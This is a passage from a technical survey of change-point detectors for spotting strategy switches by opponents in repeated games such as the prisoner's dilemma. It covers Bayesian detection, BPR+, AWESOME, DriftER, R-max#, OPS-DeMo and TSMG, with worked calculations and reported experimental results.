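If nothing has changed, the three defections have predictive probabilities of 3/42, 4/43 and 5/44, which multiply to 0.00076. If a new run began with the first defection, the probabilities are 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, which multiply to 1/4, or 331 times as much. The same ratio is 32 for a run that began with the second defection and 4 for one that began with the third. The three ratios sum to R = 367. The calculation leaves out any change in the first 40 rounds and the small chance of two changes in the last three.

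The posterior odds that a change began in those three rounds are R × ρ/(1 − ρ). With a hazard rate ρ of 1/100, the odds are 3.7 to 1, a probability of 79%. With a hazard rate of 1/1,000, they are 0.37 to 1, or 27%. The table shows how the probability changes with each further defection.

| Defections in a row | R | Probability of a change, hazard 1/100 | Probability of a change, hazard 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
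| 1 | 7 | 7% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 56 | 36% | 5% |
| 3 | 367 | 79% | 27% |
| 4 | 2,190 | 96% | 69% |
| 5 | 11,940 | 99% | 92% |

The CUSUM detector in the previous section gave three defections in a row a likelihood ratio of 1,000 because both defection rates were known in advance. Here the observer has to estimate the old rate from only 40 rounds and knows nothing about the new one, so the same three defections are weaker evidence of a switch.

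A longer record makes the baseline more precise. After 380 cooperative moves and 20 defections, three defections in a row give R = 1,656, and at a hazard rate of 1/1,000 the probability of a change rises from 27% to 62%. A long record therefore speeds up detection here, but slows it down in a test that pools all the data.

### The hazard rate and the cut-off

As in Shiryaev's version, the observer raises the alarm when the probability of a change reaches a cut-off A. In the example, this happens when

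R ≥ A/(1 − A) × (1 − ρ)/ρ.

The right-hand side is a threshold on the evidence, and its logarithm corresponds to h in CUSUM. With a cut-off of 50%, R has to reach 99 if the hazard rate is 1/100 and 999 if it is 1/1,000. Raising the cut-off to 90% multiplies both figures by nine, to 891 and 8,991. An observer who expects frequent changes and requires 90% certainty therefore behaves almost exactly like one who expects rare changes and acts at 50%, and both raise the alarm on the fourth defection.

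An observer that assumes the wrong rate of strategy changes can misjudge how often its alarms are false. Suppose the other agent changes strategy once in 1,000 rounds on average, but the observer assumes once in 100 and raises an alarm after three defections. The observer believes that about one in five of these alarms is false, when the true figure is almost three in four.

It is therefore better to base the hazard rate on how often changes occur and the cut-off on the losses. The threshold on R is roughly the cut-off odds divided by ρ, so the best run length from the previous section, FD/(ρc), corresponds to odds of FD/c. With the figures used there, these odds are about 22 to 1, a cut-off of about 96%.

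The gambler's argument from the first section still applies, but it now guarantees an average run length of at least the required R only when one averages over counterparts whose true defection rates follow the observer's beliefs. For a particular counterpart, the average run length may be much shorter. For example, a counterpart that defects in 15% of rounds over the long run but happened to defect only twice in the first 40 will set off a false alarm sooner than the guarantee suggests.

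### A library of known strategies

After a change, Bayesian online change-point detection builds a new baseline from scratch, because it assumes that behaviour before the change gives no information about behaviour after it. This wastes data if the counterpart returns to a strategy that the observer has met before. Bayesian policy reuse, a method by Rosman, Hawasly and Ramamoorthy, keeps a library of known tasks and good policies for them. Hernandez-Leal, Taylor and colleagues adapted it to opponents as BPR+ in *Identifying and Tracking Switching, Non-Stationary Opponents* (2016).

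The library holds a distribution of payoffs for each pairing of an opponent's strategy with one of the observer's policies. The observer starts with a belief, which assigns a probability to each strategy in the library. After every round, it multiplies each strategy's probability by how likely the payoff it received would be if the opponent were using that strategy. It then rescales the probabilities to add up to one and uses them to choose its next policy.

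Repeated updates push the observer's belief in unused strategies towards zero, so the longer an opponent stays with one strategy, the more evidence the observer needs to recognise a switch. BPR+ avoids this by adding a small positive value to keep every belief above zero, which has the same effect as the reset in CUSUM. Suppose the library has two strategies, no belief can fall below 0.001, and the observer responds to the second strategy once its probability reaches 50%. This procedure is exactly CUSUM with a threshold of ln 999, or 6.91.

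A library of strategies also helps to separate harmful changes from harmless ones. An observer who recognises the new strategy knows whether to respond differently, which an alarm alone does not show.

Hernandez-Leal and colleagues tested BPR+ in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs were the same as in the previous section, except that a lone defector earned 4 points instead of 5. The opponent used three strategies. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Pavlov cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and defects otherwise. Bully always defects.

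Against an opponent that never switched, BPR+ reached the best possible payoff in fewer than 5 rounds, while a priori MDP-CL took about 15 rounds against Bully and more than 20 against Pavlov. Both methods were given the three strategies in advance, but a priori MDP-CL explored at random until one of them matched the data perfectly. When the opponent switched from tit-for-tat to Bully halfway through a 100-round game, BPR+ detected the switch within 3 rounds and a priori MDP-CL took more than 30.

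The next table shows average points per round, over 100 repetitions, in games with one switch at the midpoint. The omniscient player responds perfectly from the moment of the switch. WOLF-PHC is a learning algorithm designed for opponents that change slowly.

| Opponent's strategies | Omniscient | BPR+ | BPR+ without drift exploration | A priori MDP-CL | WOLF-PHC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bully, then tit-for-tat | 2.00 | 1.67 | 0.99 | 1.29 | 1.09 |
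| Tit-for-tat, then Bully | 2.00 | 1.90 | 1.95 | 1.65 | 1.34 |
| Tit-for-tat, then Pavlov | 3.00 | 2.98 | 2.99 | 2.81 | 2.08 |
| Average of all six pairings | 2.33 | 2.23 | 2.15 | 2.00 | 1.60 |

No threshold can solve the problem in the first row. The observer's best response to Bully is to defect. If the opponent then changes to tit-for-tat, it copies the observer's defections and looks exactly like Bully. As long as the observer keeps defecting, the KL divergence between the two strategies is zero and the detection delay is infinite. The observer earns 1 point per round when it could earn 3.

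Hernandez-Leal and colleagues call this shadowing. Their remedy is drift exploration, in which the observer keeps trying other moves even after it has found a good policy. In these tests it explored more when recent payoffs were low. Exploration raised the average in the first row from 0.99 to 1.67. The observer still scored 33 points less over the game than the omniscient player, about what it would lose in 16 rounds of undetected tit-for-tat, although some of that gap comes from exploratory cooperation with Bully. Against the other pairings, exploration lowered the score only slightly, for example by 5 points per game when tit-for-tat gave way to Bully.

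The observer's exploration can look like defection to the other agent. Bully and tit-for-tat follow fixed rules under which a test move affects their play for at most the next round, but an agent with its own change-point detector might react to it for longer.

Another major reason for the short delays is that all three opponent strategies are free of accidents, so a single unexpected payoff is strong evidence of a switch. The experiments measure payoffs and speed of adaptation, but not how often the method wrongly concludes that an accident-prone opponent has switched.

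### Opponents that replace one another

An observer may also face a series of different opponents without being told when one replaces another. In *Learning against sequential opponents in repeated stochastic games*, Hernandez-Leal and Kaisers combine Bayesian beliefs with PEPPER, J. W. Crandall's learning algorithm for repeated games in which moves also change the state of play. They call their method OLSI ("opponent learning in sequential interactions"). Yang, Hao and colleagues, whose work appears below, call the combination Bayes-Pepper.

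During a game, the observer updates its belief about the opponent's type after every move. Between games it allows for a replacement:

new belief = (1 − ρ_n) × old belief + ρ_n × prior,

where ρ_n is the probability of a switch after n games with the same opponent. This is a hazard rate that depends on the age of the run, and it makes the threshold vary over time. Suppose there are three types with equal prior probabilities, and the observer's belief is 97% for a friendly opponent and 1.5% for each of the others. If ρ_n is close to zero, new evidence has to outweigh odds of about 65 to 1 before the observer prefers a hostile type. If ρ_n is 50%, the belief in a friend drops to 65% and the odds to less than 4 to 1. The observer can then detect a switch much faster, but it will also misread a friendly opponent more easily.

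Hernandez-Leal and Kaisers tested OLSI in a small grid world with two goals, worth 10 and 5 points. A friendly opponent let the learner reach the better goal, and a hostile one blocked it. The opponent's type alternated every 10 games. After about 100 games of learning, OLSI collected the larger reward against the friendly opponent and the smaller one against the hostile opponent. PEPPER alone, which used a single model for all opponents, mostly took the smaller reward even against the friendly opponent. In 10 runs of 500 games each, OLSI's later payoffs were similar to those of an omniscient player.

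This test helped the observer considerably by giving it a model of switching times centred on the true interval, a normal distribution with a mean of 10 games and a standard deviation of 1. A real observer would have to estimate the interval. If it expected a switch every 10 games but the opponent kept the same strategy for 30, it would be more prone to false alarms around the tenth game, when no switch had occurred.

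### Outliers that look like changes

A single accidental defection can trigger a Bayesian detector, especially after a long record of cooperation. Suppose a counterpart has cooperated 400 times without defecting. In the Beta-Bernoulli model, the first defection gives a likelihood ratio of R = 201 in favour of a change, which with a hazard rate of 1/100 means a 67% probability that the strategy has changed. After two more cooperative moves the probability falls to 26%, but an observer with a 50% cut-off has already raised the alarm.

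Payoffs, prices and response times can take extreme values, which a Bayesian detector can mistake for a change in strategy. Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas (2018), in *Doubly Robust Bayesian Inference for Non-Stationary Streaming Data with β-Divergences*, explain this through the ratio between two predictive probabilities. An outlier is very improbable under the current run, whose predictions have narrowed over many observations. It is less improbable under a new run, because the prior is broad. The outlier therefore moves the odds towards a change, often by a large factor.

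Knoblauch and colleagues show that using a model with heavier tails, which allows for occasional extreme values, does little to prevent false alarms caused by outliers. Heavier tails make an outlier more probable under both the old run and the new one, and detection depends only on the ratio of those two probabilities.

Knoblauch and colleagues replace the log-likelihood with a score based on the β-divergence, a measure of distance between distributions. As an observation moves away from the prediction, its influence on this score first rises, as it does with the log-likelihood, and then falls, so extreme values have little effect. β controls how soon the influence starts to fall, and as β goes to zero the method reduces to the ordinary one. For linear regression models, they prove that a suitable combination of β and hazard rate prevents any single outlier from making a change more probable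 than no change.

Knoblauch and colleagues tested their robust method on the well-log data that Adams and MacKay had used, but left in the outliers that earlier studies had usually removed. With the ordinary method, the most probable run length fell to zero 145 times, and more than 90% of the changes declared on that basis were false. A more careful rule, which looks for the most probable division of the whole series, still mistook 8 outliers for changes, a false discovery rate above 40%, while the robust method mistook none. On air-pollution data from 29 stations in London, the robust method found one change, at the introduction of the congestion charge in February 2003, while more than 90% of the ordinary method's discoveries were false.

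The gap between the first two rules shows how much the results depend on how a detector turns the posterior into an alarm. The tests on both data sets measure false discoveries and prediction errors but not detection delay, which also matters to an observer of other agents. A detector that discounts extreme observations will react more slowly when a real betrayal produces one. The theorem covers isolated outliers, but a counterpart that tries defection for several rounds in a row produces a cluster of them, which even a robust detector may treat as a change.

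### Guarantees on false alarms and delay

A Bayesian posterior is a reliable guide to action only if the prior is roughly right. An observer with little confidence in its hazard rate may prefer a guarantee like CUSUM's. *Distributed Consensus Algorithm for Decision-Making in Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandit* (2023) points out that research on Bayesian online detection seldom analysed the methods' false-alarm rates and delays.

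*Restarted Bayesian Online Change-point Detector achieves Optimal Detection Delay* (Alami, Maillard and Féraud, 2020) presents a modified Bayesian change-point detector. It has a separate forecaster for each possible start of the current run, which predicts the next observation from the data since that start. Each forecaster's weight depends on how well it has predicted so far. While nothing changes, the weight concentrates on the forecaster that began at the last restart, since it has the most data. After a change, the old data make that forecaster's predictions worse, and one that started later overtakes it in weight. The detector then declares a change, discards the earlier data and starts again.

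This simplification makes the method easier to analyse. Alami and colleagues derive limits on the false-alarm probability and detection delay for records of finite length. The observer need not know the distribution before or after the change. As false alarms become rarer, the delay approaches the lowest that any detector can achieve. Alami and colleagues report that, in experiments on synthetic and real data, the detector outperformed the improved generalised likelihood ratio test, a leading non-Bayesian method, and compared favourably with the original Bayesian detector.

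To limit the probability of any false alarm over a whole relationship, however long, an observer has to raise the threshold as the record grows. The increase need only be logarithmic, so the observer takes slightly longer to detect defection by a counterpart with a long history of cooperation.

The analysis of the restarted detector assumes independent yes-or-no observations whose rate stays constant between changes. Cooperation and defection fit the yes-or-no format, but a counterpart that responds to the observer's moves does not produce independent observations. *Restarted Bayesian Online Change-point Detection for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (Alami, Mahfoud and Moulines, 2023) extends the detector to observations with more than two possible values and to environments whose next state depends on the current state and action. This extension covers a strategy such as tit-for-tat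 if the observer includes the last moves in the state, but not learning drift, which leaves no constant stretches between changes.

### A counterpart outside the library

Beliefs over a library of strategies always add up to one, so an observer can become confident in a known strategy merely because the others fit even worse. BPR+ therefore also checks how well each strategy in the library fits on its own, by averaging the probabilities it gives to the payoffs over a window of recent rounds. If every strategy's average is too low, BPR+ classifies the opponent's strategy as new. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues used a window of 7 rounds and a threshold of 0.8, which they chose by experiment.

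These settings suit opponents that make no mistakes. As a rough illustration, suppose the correct strategy in the library assigns probability 1 to each expected payoff and 0 to each unexpected one. One unexpected payoff in seven lowers the average to 0.86, but two lower it to 0.71, below the limit. An opponent that accidentally departs from its strategy in 5% of rounds would fail the test in about 4% of windows, and one that explores in 15% of rounds would fail in about 28%. An observer of such opponents would have to account for these departures in the library or lower the limit.

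After the test detects a new strategy, BPR+ explores to learn how the opponent responds to each situation, computes a best response and adds both the strategy and the response to its library. In one experiment, the library initially contained tit-for-tat and Pavlov but not Bully, and the opponent changed strategy every 100 rounds. Bully first appeared at round 100, and BPR+ took about 60 rounds to learn it. When Bully returned at round 300, BPR+ recognised it in about 3 rounds.

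The advantage of BPR+ over other methods shrank in longer games. With a random switch every 200 rounds and no initial knowledge, BPR+ averaged 2.17 points per round over 2,000 rounds, against 2.11 for a priori MDP-CL and 2.32 for the omniscient player. *A Bayesian Approach for Learning and Tracking Switching, Non-Stationary Opponents* (Hernandez-Leal, Rosman and colleagues, 2016) reports 2.24 against 2.18 when both methods knew all the strategies from the start. Both differences are statistically significant, but each is only 0.06 points. If switches are rare, a delay of tens of rounds has little effect on the total. Comparing the two experiments does not show how much prior knowledge helps, because the opponents' sequences differed and the omniscient player could earn 2.53 in the second.

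*Towards Efficient Detection and Optimal Response against Sophisticated Opponents* (Yang, Hao and colleagues, 2018) uses a similar test based on the observer's recent win rate. Yang and colleagues note that a longer memory makes the test more accurate but increases the detection delay, and they choose the memory length by simulation. They also criticise BPR+ and its relatives for assuming that opponents switch at random among fixed strategies, when an opponent may itself use Bayesian reasoning to predict the observer. Their own method adds a model of what the opponent believes about the observer. Once it detects an unknown strategy, however, it assumes, as BPR+ does, that the opponent will keep that strategy while the observer learns it. Yang and colleagues warn that the learning may otherwise not converge.

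A counterpart that is still learning violates this assumption. If BPR+ needs about 60 rounds to model a strategy, and the counterpart's behaviour drifts substantially in that time, the finished model averages policies the counterpart no longer follows. The test may then fail again and start another learning phase. Each phase adds an entry for a strategy that the counterpart may never use again. It also requires the observer to play exploratory moves that earn less and may disturb the counterpart's own learning.

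Detectors without a library don't have to search for a matching entry. DriftER, for example, detects a switch from a rise in its own prediction errors. Bayesian online change-point detection also needs no library, but it splits gradual learning into short runs and reports a change at each boundary, even if the counterpart is improving. Suppose a counterpart defects in 10 of its first 20 rounds while it experiments, then cooperates 12 times in a row. With a uniform prior and a hazard rate of 1/100, the probability that a change began in those 12 rounds is just over 50%.

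An observer concerned with defection should therefore check whether the defection rate rose or fell before responding. After a run of 12 cooperative moves, the expected defection rate is 7%, down from 50% in the earlier rounds, so the alarm is no reason to retaliate. The check does not help if the other agent's learning temporarily raises its defection rate, as exploration often does.

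## Detectors built for opponents that switch strategies

Researchers in multi-agent learning have also built detectors that need no prior over change points. These detectors compare a counterpart's actions with a model of it and raise an alarm when the two no longer match. The observer then explores and relearns instead of retaliating, so a false alarm leads to some rounds of poor play but not necessarily to conflict. The detectors differ in their baselines and thresholds.

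### AWESOME and its shrinking tolerances

Conitzer and Sandholm (2007) describe AWESOME ("Adapt When Everybody is Stationary, Otherwise Move to Equilibrium"), an algorithm they first presented in 2003. They designed it to learn the best response to any opponent with a fixed strategy, and to settle on a Nash equilibrium when all players use it. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Rival algorithms with both properties assume that a player can observe the probabilities with which others choose their moves. AWESOME uses only the moves, so it has to test whether the probabilities have changed.

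AWESOME computes an equilibrium in advance, starts by playing its part of it, and divides the game into blocks of rounds called epochs. After each epoch, it compares how often each player chose each action with the equilibrium probabilities. If any frequency is off by more than a tolerance, AWESOME stops assuming that everyone is playing the equilibrium. It then picks an action at random and plays it constantly, switching to another only if the last epoch shows a clear gain from doing so. During this phase, it also compares each player's frequencies with those of the previous epoch. If any of them has changed by more than a second tolerance, AWESOME discards everything it has learned and restarts from the equilibrium.

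If its tolerances and epoch lengths stayed constant, this test would eventually raise a false alarm, as a repeated significance test does, and AWESOME would restart against an opponent that had never changed. It would also never detect a change smaller than the tolerance. Conitzer and Sandholm solve both problems by shrinking the tolerances towards zero and lengthening the epochs fast enough that false alarms still become rarer.

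Their proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, which says that a random quantity lies further than x from its mean with a probability of at most its variance divided by x². In an epoch of N rounds, the frequency of an action has a variance of at most 1/(4N). Two epochs can differ by more than ε only if at least one of them is more than ε/2 from the true probability, and for a single action and epoch the chance of that is at most 1/(Nε²). If the players have K actions between them, the chance that any frequency is that far off is at most K/(Nε²). Conitzer and Sandholm choose N so that this bound is no more than 1 − 2^(−1/t²) in epoch t, with ε as the tolerance for the following epoch. The probability that no epoch ever goes wrong is then at least

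2^(−1) × 2^(−1/4) × 2^(−1/9) × ... = 2^(−π²/6) ≈ 0.32.

The product stays above zero because the exponents have a finite sum. Against an opponent with a fixed strategy, the detector therefore has at least a 32% chance of never raising a false alarm, so the average run length is infinite.

AWESOME can still cause a restart by changing its own action. If each player has two actions, its random first choice is a best response at least half the time, which leaves at least a 16% chance that it never restarts again. The same chance applies after each restart, so AWESOME restarts at most about five times on average. It also cannot settle permanently on a bad response, because its shrinking tolerances eventually reveal the mistake.

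The delay grows enormously in return. The table shows the published schedule for two players with two actions each, using the 1/t tolerance from Conitzer and Sandholm's experiments.

| Epoch | Length | Tolerated difference from the previous epoch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 rounds | 100 percentage points |
| 2 | 227 rounds | 50 points |
| 3 | 864 rounds | 33 points |
| 4 | 2,359 rounds | 25 points |
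| 10 | about 70,000 rounds | 10 points |

An opponent that changes strategy during epoch 10 may play tens of thousands of rounds before the next test. The restarted Bayesian detector in the previous section also limits false alarms however long the interaction lasts, but its delay grows only with the logarithm of the record's length. Much of AWESOME's delay comes from using Chebyshev's inequality, which gives a very loose bound for averages of independent moves. With Hoeffding's inequality, which is tighter for such averages, epoch 10 would need about 1,700 rounds for the same protection against false alarms. Conitzer and Sandholm leave open which schedules converge fastest.

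The test can also miss a change in the middle of an epoch entirely. If the counterpart's defection rate rises from 5% to 50% halfway through epoch 3, the rate for the whole epoch is about 27.5%, which is 22.5 points from the rates in both epoch 2 and epoch 4. Both differences are within the tolerances of 33 and 25 points, so AWESOME will probably miss the change.

AWESOME also tests its own actions. A player that follows the equilibrium chooses some moves at random, and by chance those moves may look like a different strategy. Other copies of AWESOME would then restart, so the copy that made the moves restarts with them. Each copy can in effect predict the false alarms that its own actions cause in the others because they all run the same test on the same data.

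In rock-paper-scissors and a game devised by Lloyd Shapley, copies of AWESOME played each other for 2,500 rounds and never rejected the equilibrium. Against an opponent with a fixed strategy, AWESOME took longer to find the best response than fictitious play, a simple method that responds to the opponent's whole record. Conitzer and Sandholm did not test an opponent that switched strategies.

AWESOME returns to an equilibrium of a single round, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. This also matters to an observer who wants to protect cooperation. Conitzer and Sandholm acknowledge that cooperation can be an equilibrium of the repeated game and may give higher payoffs, but whether it is an equilibrium depends on how the players value future rounds.

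### DriftER and its run of wrong predictions

DriftER, short for "Drift based on Error Rate", uses a learned model of the opponent as its baseline. The model is a Markov decision process, which gives the reward and the probability of each next situation for each action in each situation. In the prisoner's dilemma, the situation might be each player's last move. DriftER explores for a set number of rounds, builds the model, computes the best policy against it and then predicts the next situation in every round.

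*Detecting Switches Against Non-Stationary Opponents* (Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues, 2017) describes DriftER, a method for detecting when an opponent switches strategies. DriftER records whether each prediction about the opponent was right and calculates a 95% confidence interval for the error rate using the Wilson score, a standard formula for proportions. If the interval's upper limit rises n times in a row, DriftER registers a switch and learns a new model of the opponent.

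Under the Wilson formula, a wrong prediction always raises the upper limit and a correct one always lowers it. An alarm therefore requires n wrong predictions in a row, regardless of the confidence level or the length of the record, which makes n the test's threshold.

Hernandez-Leal and colleagues prove that DriftER detects a switch with probability 1 − δ if n is on the order of ln δ / ln q. They assume that the opponent does not switch while DriftER is learning, and that it explores or makes a mistake with probability at most q in each round. If these accidents are independent, the chance of n in a row is at most q^n, and setting q^n equal to δ gives the formula. This argument bounds the chance of a false alarm in any given stretch of n rounds, but not the detection delay, which depends on how often the old model's predictions fail after the switch.

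For the partner in the worked example, who defects by accident in 5% of rounds, q is 0.05. With δ = 0.001 the formula gives 2.3, so n is 3. If DriftER always predicts cooperation, it raises a false alarm every 8,420 rounds on average and takes an average of 14 rounds to detect a change to a 50% defection rate. CUSUM with a threshold of 9.21 averages about 54,000 rounds between false alarms and detects the same change in 11.3. DriftER loses evidence because one correct prediction resets its count to zero, while in CUSUM a cooperative move cancels only part of the evidence from an earlier defection. If the partner explores and defects in 15% of rounds, DriftER's average time between false alarms falls to about 350 rounds.

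A detector that monitors only a model's error rate can also miss a change in the kind of error. Suppose a counterpart cooperates in 90% of rounds and makes a harmless alternative move in the rest, then replaces that move with a harmful one. A model that always predicts cooperation is wrong 10% of the time both before and after the change. *Early Concept Drift Detection via Prediction Uncertainty* (Lu, Lu and colleagues) describes this weakness in detectors for data streams, which often miss a change in its early stages because the error rate has not yet changed. The paper proposes using an index of the model's uncertainty about its predictions instead.

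Hernandez-Leal and colleagues illustrate DriftER with an opponent that switches strategy at round 750. DriftER detected the switch and learned a new model, which lowered its error rate again, while a learner without a detector kept its outdated model and played suboptimally. *Efficiently detecting switches against non-stationary opponents* (Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues, 2017) reports that DriftER outperformed leading algorithms in games such as the prisoner's dilemma and in Power TAC, a simulated energy market where competing brokers buy electricity wholesale and sell it to customers. TacTex, a past Power TAC champion, had learned to bid efficiently but could not adapt quickly when a rival suddenly changed strategy.

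### Looking for switches that normal play hides

MDP-CL, an earlier algorithm from the same group, compares two models instead of counting errors. It plays at random for w rounds, learns a model of the opponent and adopts the best response. After each later block of w rounds, it learns a second model and measures its distance from the first. If the distance exceeds a threshold, κ, it discards both models and starts again. A larger w makes the models more accurate but lengthens the delay, because MDP-CL can detect a switch only at the end of a block.

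No value of κ helps if the observer's own moves hide the switch. For example, tit-for-tat looks exactly like Bully to an observer that always defects, as the previous section described. *An exploration strategy for non-stationary opponents* (Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues, 2016) studied how much an observer should explore to uncover such switches. In one test, the observer negotiates to buy an item it values at 10. The seller first insists on a price of 8, but from round 100 on it accepts 6 if the buyer waits. MDP-CL kept offering 8 and never discovered the lower price.

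Adding random moves to MDP-CL solved this problem, but more negotiations failed. The best version, which explored 40% of the time, raised the average reward from 1.73 to 1.80 but lowered the share of successful negotiations from 89% to 86%. With 90% exploration, the average reward fell to 1.39 and the success rate to 68%.

R-max# explores more selectively. It is based on R-max, an algorithm that assumes any action it has not tried often enough in a given situation will earn the maximum reward, and therefore tries it. R-max# restores this assumption for any combination of situation and action it has not updated for τ rounds. This encourages it to retry old options, and if the opponent has switched, the new results replace the old ones.

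R-max# has no alarm, so strictly it has no false alarms, but choosing τ involves a similar trade-off. A small τ makes the observer keep re-exploring behaviour that has not changed, while a large one makes it take longer to detect a switch. The next table shows the average reward in the same negotiation, where the seller changed strategy at round 100.

| τ | Average reward | Successful negotiations |
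|---|---|---|
| 20 rounds | 1.10 | 61% |
| 60 rounds | 1.64 | 72% |
| 80 rounds | 2.03 | 77% |
| 100 rounds | 2.16 | 81% |
| 120 rounds | 1.94 | 81% |
| 140 rounds | 1.75 | 81% |
| No re-exploration (R-max) | 1.79 | 91% |

R-max# beat plain R-max only when τ, its re-exploration interval, was close to the time of the switch. An observer that re-explored every 20 or 60 rounds would have done better with plain R-max, which ignores the possibility of a change. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues suggest matching τ to the expected switching times if the observer can learn them, which makes τ similar to an assumed hazard rate.

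Hernandez-Leal and colleagues also prove that R-max# learns a near-optimal response to a new strategy with high probability. The proof requires the opponent to keep each strategy for at least 2τ steps, so that R-max# has time for a full round of re-exploration even if the opponent switches just after a round ends. It also requires R-max# to relearn every combination of situation and action within a set time. They concede that this may not hold in some settings.

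In the prisoner's dilemma, the opponent could switch between tit-for-tat, Pavlov and Bully in any round. The next table gives the average points per round in games of 1,000 rounds, for two switch probabilities.

| Algorithm | 2% chance of a switch | 1% chance of a switch |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge of switches | 2.32 | 2.33 |
| R-max# combined with MDP-CL's test | 2.05 | 2.09 |
| MDP-CL with random exploration | 1.94 | 2.05 |
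| MDP-CL | 1.70 | 1.84 |
| R-max# | 1.69 | 1.73 |

Exploration clearly helped MDP-CL, but R-max# without a test did no better than MDP-CL without exploration. One likely reason is that, with τ set to 55, the proof requires at least 110 rounds between switches, while the average gap was 50 to 100 rounds. Combining exploration with testing gave the best results, but at a 1% switching rate the combined algorithm's lead over MDP-CL with random exploration was not statistically significant.

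### OPS-DeMo and the strictness factor

*Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs* (Mridul, Khan and colleagues, 2024) presents OPS-DeMo, the Online Policy Switch-Detection Model, which is designed for settings where rewards are too rare to reveal a switch. Like BPR+, it relies on a bank of known policies, but it tracks the opponent's actions instead of the observer's payoffs. The observer trains a response to each policy in advance and keeps a running error for each policy during play.

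If a policy gives probability p to the action that the opponent takes, the observed error is 1 − p. The algorithm adds this error to the running total and subtracts a decay, d:

new running error = old running error + (1 − p) − d,

d = αE + (1 − α)U.

E is the average error when the opponent follows the policy, and U is the average error when it chooses uniformly at random among all actions. Mridul and colleagues call α the strictness factor. The running error cannot fall below zero or rise above the threshold. When the running error of the policy that the observer currently assumes reaches the threshold, OPS-DeMo switches to the policy with the lowest running error and halves that error so that it does not immediately switch again.

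This is CUSUM with a different score. The strictness factor determines how large a departure from the policy makes the sum rise on average. For a partner who defects in 5% of rounds, E is 0.095 and U is 0.5. The table gives the defection rate at which the sum starts to rise on average, for the four values of α that Mridul and colleagues tested. With only two moves, the rule is equivalent to a CUSUM detector for a particular change, which the last column gives.

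| Strictness factor | Defection rate at which the sum starts to rise | Equivalent CUSUM design |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 14% | 5% against 28% |
| 0.90 | 9.5% | 5% against 16% |
| 0.95 | 7.3% | 5% against 10% |
| 0.99 | 5.5% | 5% against 6% |

All four settings would eventually produce a false alarm against a partner that explores at 15%, because the running error would rise steadily. The CUSUM detector in the worked example tolerated exploration rates of up to 21.8%. With α at 0.99, the sum hardly falls back towards zero even when the partner behaves normally, so the observer needs a much higher threshold to keep false alarms rare.

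With this score, some changes can't be detected at any setting. Suppose a policy defects in 60% of rounds and the opponent changes to defecting every time. The observed error is always 0.4, below the policy's normal average of 0.48, so the running error stays at zero. The same happens whenever an opponent starts playing only the policy's most probable move. If a policy chooses uniformly among its actions, the running error never moves, whatever the opponent does. Mridul and colleagues name such policies as a problem for future work.

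OPS-DeMo was tested on a 10-by-10 grid where two predators try to catch two randomly moving prey. Predator B, the counterpart, switched from chasing one prey to the other every 100 steps. Predator A had to work out from B's moves which prey to chase. The predators earned 100 points for catching both prey within 40 steps and lost points for delays and collisions. All the policies were trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning method.

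Over 25 runs of 1,000 episodes, Predator A earned an average of 90.0 points per episode with OPS-DeMo and 60.1 with a single PPO policy. The standard deviation was also lower with OPS-DeMo, at 18.8 compared with 53.0, mainly because the predators had fewer episodes in which they failed to catch both prey. OPS-DeMo identified B's current policy more accurately as the strictness factor rose.

The comparison favours OPS-DeMo, because the single policy chose its moves from the current positions, with no memory of B's earlier moves. The bank also contained exactly the two policies that B used. The results therefore show the value of tracking a teammate's policy but do not rank OPS-DeMo against other detectors. Mridul and colleagues warn that strict settings can produce false alarms from noise, but they measure only accuracy and rewards. With a switch every 100 steps and only two known policies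 to choose from, a delay matters much more than a false alarm. An observer whose counterpart switches less often would probably want a lower strictness factor.

### A threshold between noise and the smallest change

AWESOME can miss a change in the middle of an epoch because its tolerance may exceed half the size of the change. TSMG, an algorithm from DiGiovanni and Tewari's *Thompson Sampling for Markov Games with Piecewise Stationary Opponent Policies* (2021), avoids this in theory. For each situation, it compares the opponent's action frequencies in consecutive epochs, and it resets its beliefs if the frequencies differ too much.

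DiGiovanni and Tewari measure the difference by adding up the changes in action frequencies in each situation and taking the largest total. The threshold has to be high enough that chance differences between epochs seldom cross it, but lower than half the smallest change the observer wants to catch, with a margin for noise. If a change happens partway through an epoch, that epoch's frequencies must differ from those of either the previous epoch or the next one by at least half the change. TSMG therefore detects the change within two epochs with high probability.

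A suitable threshold exists only if the epochs (the periods between switches) are long enough and the changes are large enough. The observer also needs to know the size of the smallest change and how quickly play returns to each situation. If these conditions hold and the opponent keeps each strategy long enough for TSMG to learn it, TSMG's total loss relative to a player who knows every strategy and switching time grows roughly as √(ℓT), where T is the number of rounds and ℓ is the number of epochs. The average loss per round therefore falls towards zero if switches are rare.

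DiGiovanni and Tewari's experiments used 100,000 rounds, six periods and a threshold of 1.5. Two strategies can differ by at most 2 on this measure, so the guarantee covers only thresholds up to 1. In a game with two actions, 1.5 corresponds to a shift of 75 percentage points in the probability of an action in some situation. The algorithm still did well in the prisoner's dilemma, where its loss grew roughly as the theory predicts and stayed far below the loss of the same learner without a detector. In a coordination game, the loss grew almost in proportion to the number of rounds but was still lower than without detection.

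### Opponents that never settle

All these methods assume that the opponent keeps a fixed strategy for long periods. AWESOME allows for opponents that learn at first, but its guarantee applies only if they eventually stop learning. An opponent whose strategy drifts as it learns breaks the assumption, and the effect on each test depends on what the test uses as its baseline.

Suppose a counterpart learns to cooperate, and its defection rate falls steadily from 50% to 5% over the first 1,000 rounds. With the schedule in the first table, neighbouring epochs differ by at most 24 percentage points, which stays within AWESOME's tolerance. The same improvement in epoch 10 would cause a restart, because the tolerance there is only 10 points. A tolerance that shrinks over time suits a counterpart that does most of its learning early. After a restart, however, the tolerance returns to its initial level,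 even if the counterpart finished learning long ago.

MDP-CL keeps its first model as the baseline until it raises an alarm, so small changes can add up until they cross the threshold κ. Whether DriftER raises an alarm depends on how the counterpart was behaving when the observer modelled it. If the counterpart defected in 40% of rounds, the simplest model predicts cooperation, and its predictions improve as the counterpart learns to cooperate. If the counterpart defected in 60% of rounds, the model predicts defection, so learning to cooperate makes the predictions fail and triggers an alarm.

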